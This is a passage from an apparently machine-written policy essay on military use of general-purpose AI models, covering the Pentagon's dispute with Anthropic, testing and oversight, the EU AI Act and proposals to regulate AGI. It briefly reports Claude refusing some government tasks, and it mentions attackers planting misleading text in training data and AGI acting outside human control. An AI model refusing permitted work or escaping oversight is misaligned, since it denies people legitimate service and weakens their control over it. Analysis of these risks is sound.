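An army that bought a separate narrow system for each of these jobs would need a contract, training data and perhaps several years for each one. People who know the job can adapt a general model themselves. That is the best argument for using such models, and a good one. Officials also worry about rivals. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Competition with rivals is a reason to adopt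 AI, but a much weaker reason to adopt it without testing, because an army gains little by being the first to rely on a tool that fails.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, when the two disagreed over how the military could use it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera's reporting, describes Claude's use in classified systems and reportedly in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In February, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally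 reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge struck down the designation under one law as retaliation for the company's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one.

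The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the appeals court's majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every company that trains a model has this kind of influence over it, so the same reasoning could apply to Google or OpenAI as easily as to Anthropic. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

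On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Civilian agencies can meanwhile buy Claude at a 40% discount under an agreement announced on October 27.

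Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that started the dispute, so he and Anthropic are describing the disagreement differently. Freedom Bunker also cites CNBC's report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

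An elected government has good reason not to let a company decide what its armed forces may do. But the company also has a point, because its terms applied to the model itself, whatever anyone used it for. If suppliers drop such terms, the laws of war still apply to the people who use the model, but few public rules apply to the model. Contracts are a poor substitute for law in any case, because a supplier can revise its terms or lose the customer to another supplier.

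### Uses that nobody can list in advance

A language model lacks the fixed function that a legal review of a weapon relies on. Suppose reviewers test one on 300 maintenance reports and it summarises them all without a mistake. As with the image classifier, that is good evidence that its error rate on such reports is below 1%. The next day an officer pastes in some intercepted messages and asks which sender is the commander. The system and its code haven't changed, so nothing triggers another review. But the test involved different texts and a different question, and a mistake about who the commander is would be more likely to get someone killed than a mistake about a spare part.

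If reviewers tried to test every use, fifty uses with 300 trials each would take 15,000 trials, or 180,000 a year if the supplier issued a new version every month. The platform's 2 million users would also find new uses long before the reviewers finished testing those fifty.

An AI system can also reveal sensitive information by combining data. Garrett Lee, who works for the technology company Broadcom, described in MeriTalk an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. If someone asks which units are most likely to have trouble in the next 60 days, the answer is a list of the army's weak points that no single document contained. A security officer who checked every document could still have missed this risk.

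Testing a general model is still worthwhile, because a failure in one use is a warning about others. A model that invents facts when it summarises reports, for example, will probably invent them when it reads intelligence. Success in one use is much weaker evidence about others, because they may need abilities that the test didn't measure.

Regulators could approve uses instead of models, and enforce this by limiting what each copy of a model can access and where it can send its output. A copy in a maintenance office could read only maintenance data and send answers only to the people who order parts. This would make testing manageable, but it would turn a general model into something like a narrow one and give up much of the flexibility that soldiers value.

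### One model for soldiers and civilians

Governments control many weapons as physical objects, by counting missiles, licensing exports and inspecting factories. A language model is a file of numbers, and the same file can help a pupil with homework and an officer with a list of targets. Missile controls don't cover that file, and restricting it would also affect civilian users such as the pupil.

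Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made an early version of this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2024), more than a year before GenAI.mil existed. They criticized policymakers for focusing on the risk that AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while largely ignoring armed forces' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

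Khlaaf, West and Whittaker concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models. They argue that companies train these models on enormous amounts of text that includes personal information, and that no reliable method prevents that information from contributing to surveillance or targeting. They add that adversaries can use commercial models too, so the models' military capabilities spread with them. They also argue that when armed forces use these models, attackers gain new ways into military systems, for example by planting misleading text on websites that a company will later use for training.

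The point about planted text is the strongest, because an army that uses a commercial model can't inspect everything it learned from. The point about personal data seems weaker. A model that has read a man's old forum posts doesn't know where he is today, so the phone records and drone footage that an army supplies probably matter more. Separation would also be expensive. A military model trained without the public web would probably be much worse, and few countries could afford to train one at all. The Pentagon has chosen the opposite course, and its January 2026 strategy goes further by calling for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports. (The GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.)

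### Advice that shapes an attack

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a Pentagon strategy in which AI supports personnel and military leaders remain responsible for decisions. A language model that proposes targets fits that description. It also falls outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike, though it can still greatly influence who is attacked.

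Suppose a model reads the intelligence on 500 possible targets and gives a commander the best 20. He studies them carefully, rejects five and approves 15. He has made the final decision about every attack, but the model has ruled out 480 targets that he never saw. He may notice if the list includes a school, but he has no way to tell if the model has left out a target that would have put fewer civilians at risk.

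A general model can also take over jobs from people who used to check one another's work. One analyst might identify a building as a headquarters, and another might estimate how many civilians are inside. If each would overlook a particular mistake 10% of the time, and they work independently, both will overlook it 1% of the time. If the same model does both jobs, it may repeat the mistake, and could overlook it both times in as many as 10% of cases. Narrow systems from different makers are less likely to share a weakness.

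Rules could address some of these problems without classifying the model as a weapon. They could require armed forces to record what officers asked and what the model recommended, have people examine a random sample of the targets it left out, and use a separate system or team to estimate civilian harm. These steps would take up some of the time that armed forces hope to save by using the model.

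### Who checks the models

The Pentagon's central office has few people for such work. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarises the GAO audit of October 14. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest. A council where different parts of the department discuss problems with AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

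The department reported 378 uses of AI in February, or 126 for each person in the division. That ratio overstates the workload, because the armed services do much of the checking. But the number of uses is a better guide to workload for narrow systems than for general ones, since anyone on GenAI.mil can create a new use by typing a question.

The auditors also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying for general models, because people will discover many of their uses only after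 deployment.

### A law that does regulate generality

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes a model's generality a reason to regulate it. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This is close to the everyday meaning of "general", but a company needs to know how wide the range of tasks must be for its model to qualify.

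European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only a guide. A model trained with ten times as many calculations that could only transcribe speech would not count, because it does one narrow job.

Makers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having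 systemic risk.

Training takes roughly six calculations for each adjustable number in the network and each word fragment in the text. A model with 100 billion such numbers would therefore cross the line after about 17 trillion fragments:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can do this sum before training begins. None of the measures of generality described earlier can be applied to a model that doesn't exist yet. The disadvantage is that the threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given standard halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, matching a model that now takes 10^25 calculations to train would take only about 1.25 × 10^24, and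 the new model would fall below the threshold.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a model to the public in Europe still has duties under the act if an army buys the same model, so the army may benefit from tests done for civilian use. But the act doesn't cover the army's use of the model to choose targets.

The legal reason for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The act's preamble also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. That may one day be true for autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with the use of models that only advise, and the talks in Geneva would not produce one.

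### Proposals that depend on a threshold

Several proposals treat AGI or superintelligence as a security problem in its own right. Each needs either a way to recognise when AI is close to that level or a reason why it doesn't need one.

The most aggressive proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that if one country tried to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Each country would expect this, so none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

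The main danger sign, in their account, is AI research that runs without people, which spies would have to detect. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than they admit, because a rival could miss a breakthrough that needed little computing or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. METR's experience supports him. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, it remained unsure how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Supporters can answer that a threat may deter even if its target isn't sure what would trigger it. But uncertainty also makes it easier to bomb a data centre by mistake, and the country that owned it might treat that as an attack rather than a malfunction.

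Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND took a more cautious approach in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They warned that AGI might produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power between countries, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, or act as an agent outside human control, and that the race to build it could make war more likely. They didn't propose a test for AGI because they wanted governments to prepare for all five problems without knowing when, or whether, AGI would arrive.

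That is sensible, particularly as some of the problems don't require AGI at all. A narrow system that excelled only at biology could still help a terrorist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), arguing that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects, because those depend on how quickly people adopt the technology. The evidence from companies fits their view fairly well. Their view applies less well to computer attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or win over customers.

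Others want to prohibit superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and there was strong public support for building it. The statement left the legal definition of "superintelligence" to others.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a definition of AGI. The bill would prohibit a machine that was only as good as people at most office work, which Bostrom would not call superintelligent. The definition also doesn't specify which people the machine has to match.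 The ban might already cover systems on sale if the standard is unskilled adults, but it might not apply for years if the standard is the best experts. A second part of the definition covers any AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity, however broad or narrow it is.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The European law uses the same number but also requires that the system be general. Critics warn that slowing American development could make the country less competitive. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

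Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a ban on November 30 as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he proposed independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be banned. Amodei's company would lose most of its business under a ban, but that doesn't affect his argument about other countries. A delay before self-improvement is easier to define than superintelligence, though regulators would still have to decide which models were "powerful" and what counted as help.

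The defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI, by April 2026. The committee must study where the technology is going, what adversaries are doing and what policy the department should adopt, and report by the end of January 2027. It will have to decide for itself how to recognise AGI. Its usefulness will depend on the people who staff it, and the council that stopped meeting for months is not an encouraging precedent.

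| Law or proposal | What triggers action | How officials would recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations | The maker calculates and reports the computing |
| Mutual sabotage | A rival's bid for superintelligence | Spying, especially for AI research without people |
| RAND's five problems | Nothing specific | No test, because governments would prepare in advance |
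| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training with at least 10^25 calculations | Computing used |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower them | A new department would monitor the systems |
| Pentagon steering committee | Nothing automatic | Its own analysis of trends |

The triggers that officials can measure most easily are the weakest indicators of a model's ability. A practical rule might use the amount of computing to decide which models regulators test, and the test results to decide what happens next. The European law already does something like this for civilian models.

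### "Super intelligence" as the official word for AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes his explanation that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. It also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls the change "just marketing".

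The full text of the order, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It doesn't require a system to be general, let alone better than people. A program that sorts photographs of trucks from photographs of tanks therefore officially counts as super intelligence, although it is a clear example of narrow AI.

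The armed forces have quickly adopted the term "super intelligence". *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) describes a Navy memo that uses it in operational orders, wargame documents and strategic assessments, but keeps "artificial intelligence" when citing statutes. On November 13 the Pentagon's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with the same programmes as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that in October an official at the Defense Logistics Agency had already described supply data as "SI-ready" when discussing forecasts of which parts the armed forces will need.

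So far the legal effect is small. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and places no duties on private companies. Marine Corps guidance also leaves the rules on security, purchasing and responsible use unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

The terminology causes trouble when rules must distinguish superintelligence from other AI. Suppose Congress barred superintelligence from controlling nuclear weapons. A Navy instruction implementing that law would have to use nearly the same term for the forbidden machine and for the program that predicts when a pump will fail. A cautious officer might switch off both, while a less cautious one might assume the ban had no specific target. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* makes a similar point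 about confusion and notes that the same word appears in the bill to ban the technology. The order also has no new name for AGI, so in official language super intelligence now includes systems far less capable than AGI.

A larger change could follow. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of the most advanced systems. It didn't require him to publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most advanced systems and replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term in existing laws, those laws might no longer cover narrow systems, including software that picks out targets. If the definition stayed as broad as the current one, the new word would remain a synonym for AI.

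Regulators can avoid most of the confusion by describing the ability or use that concerns them. A rule against letting any computer system order a nuclear launch, for example, would mean the same thing whatever the government called the system.
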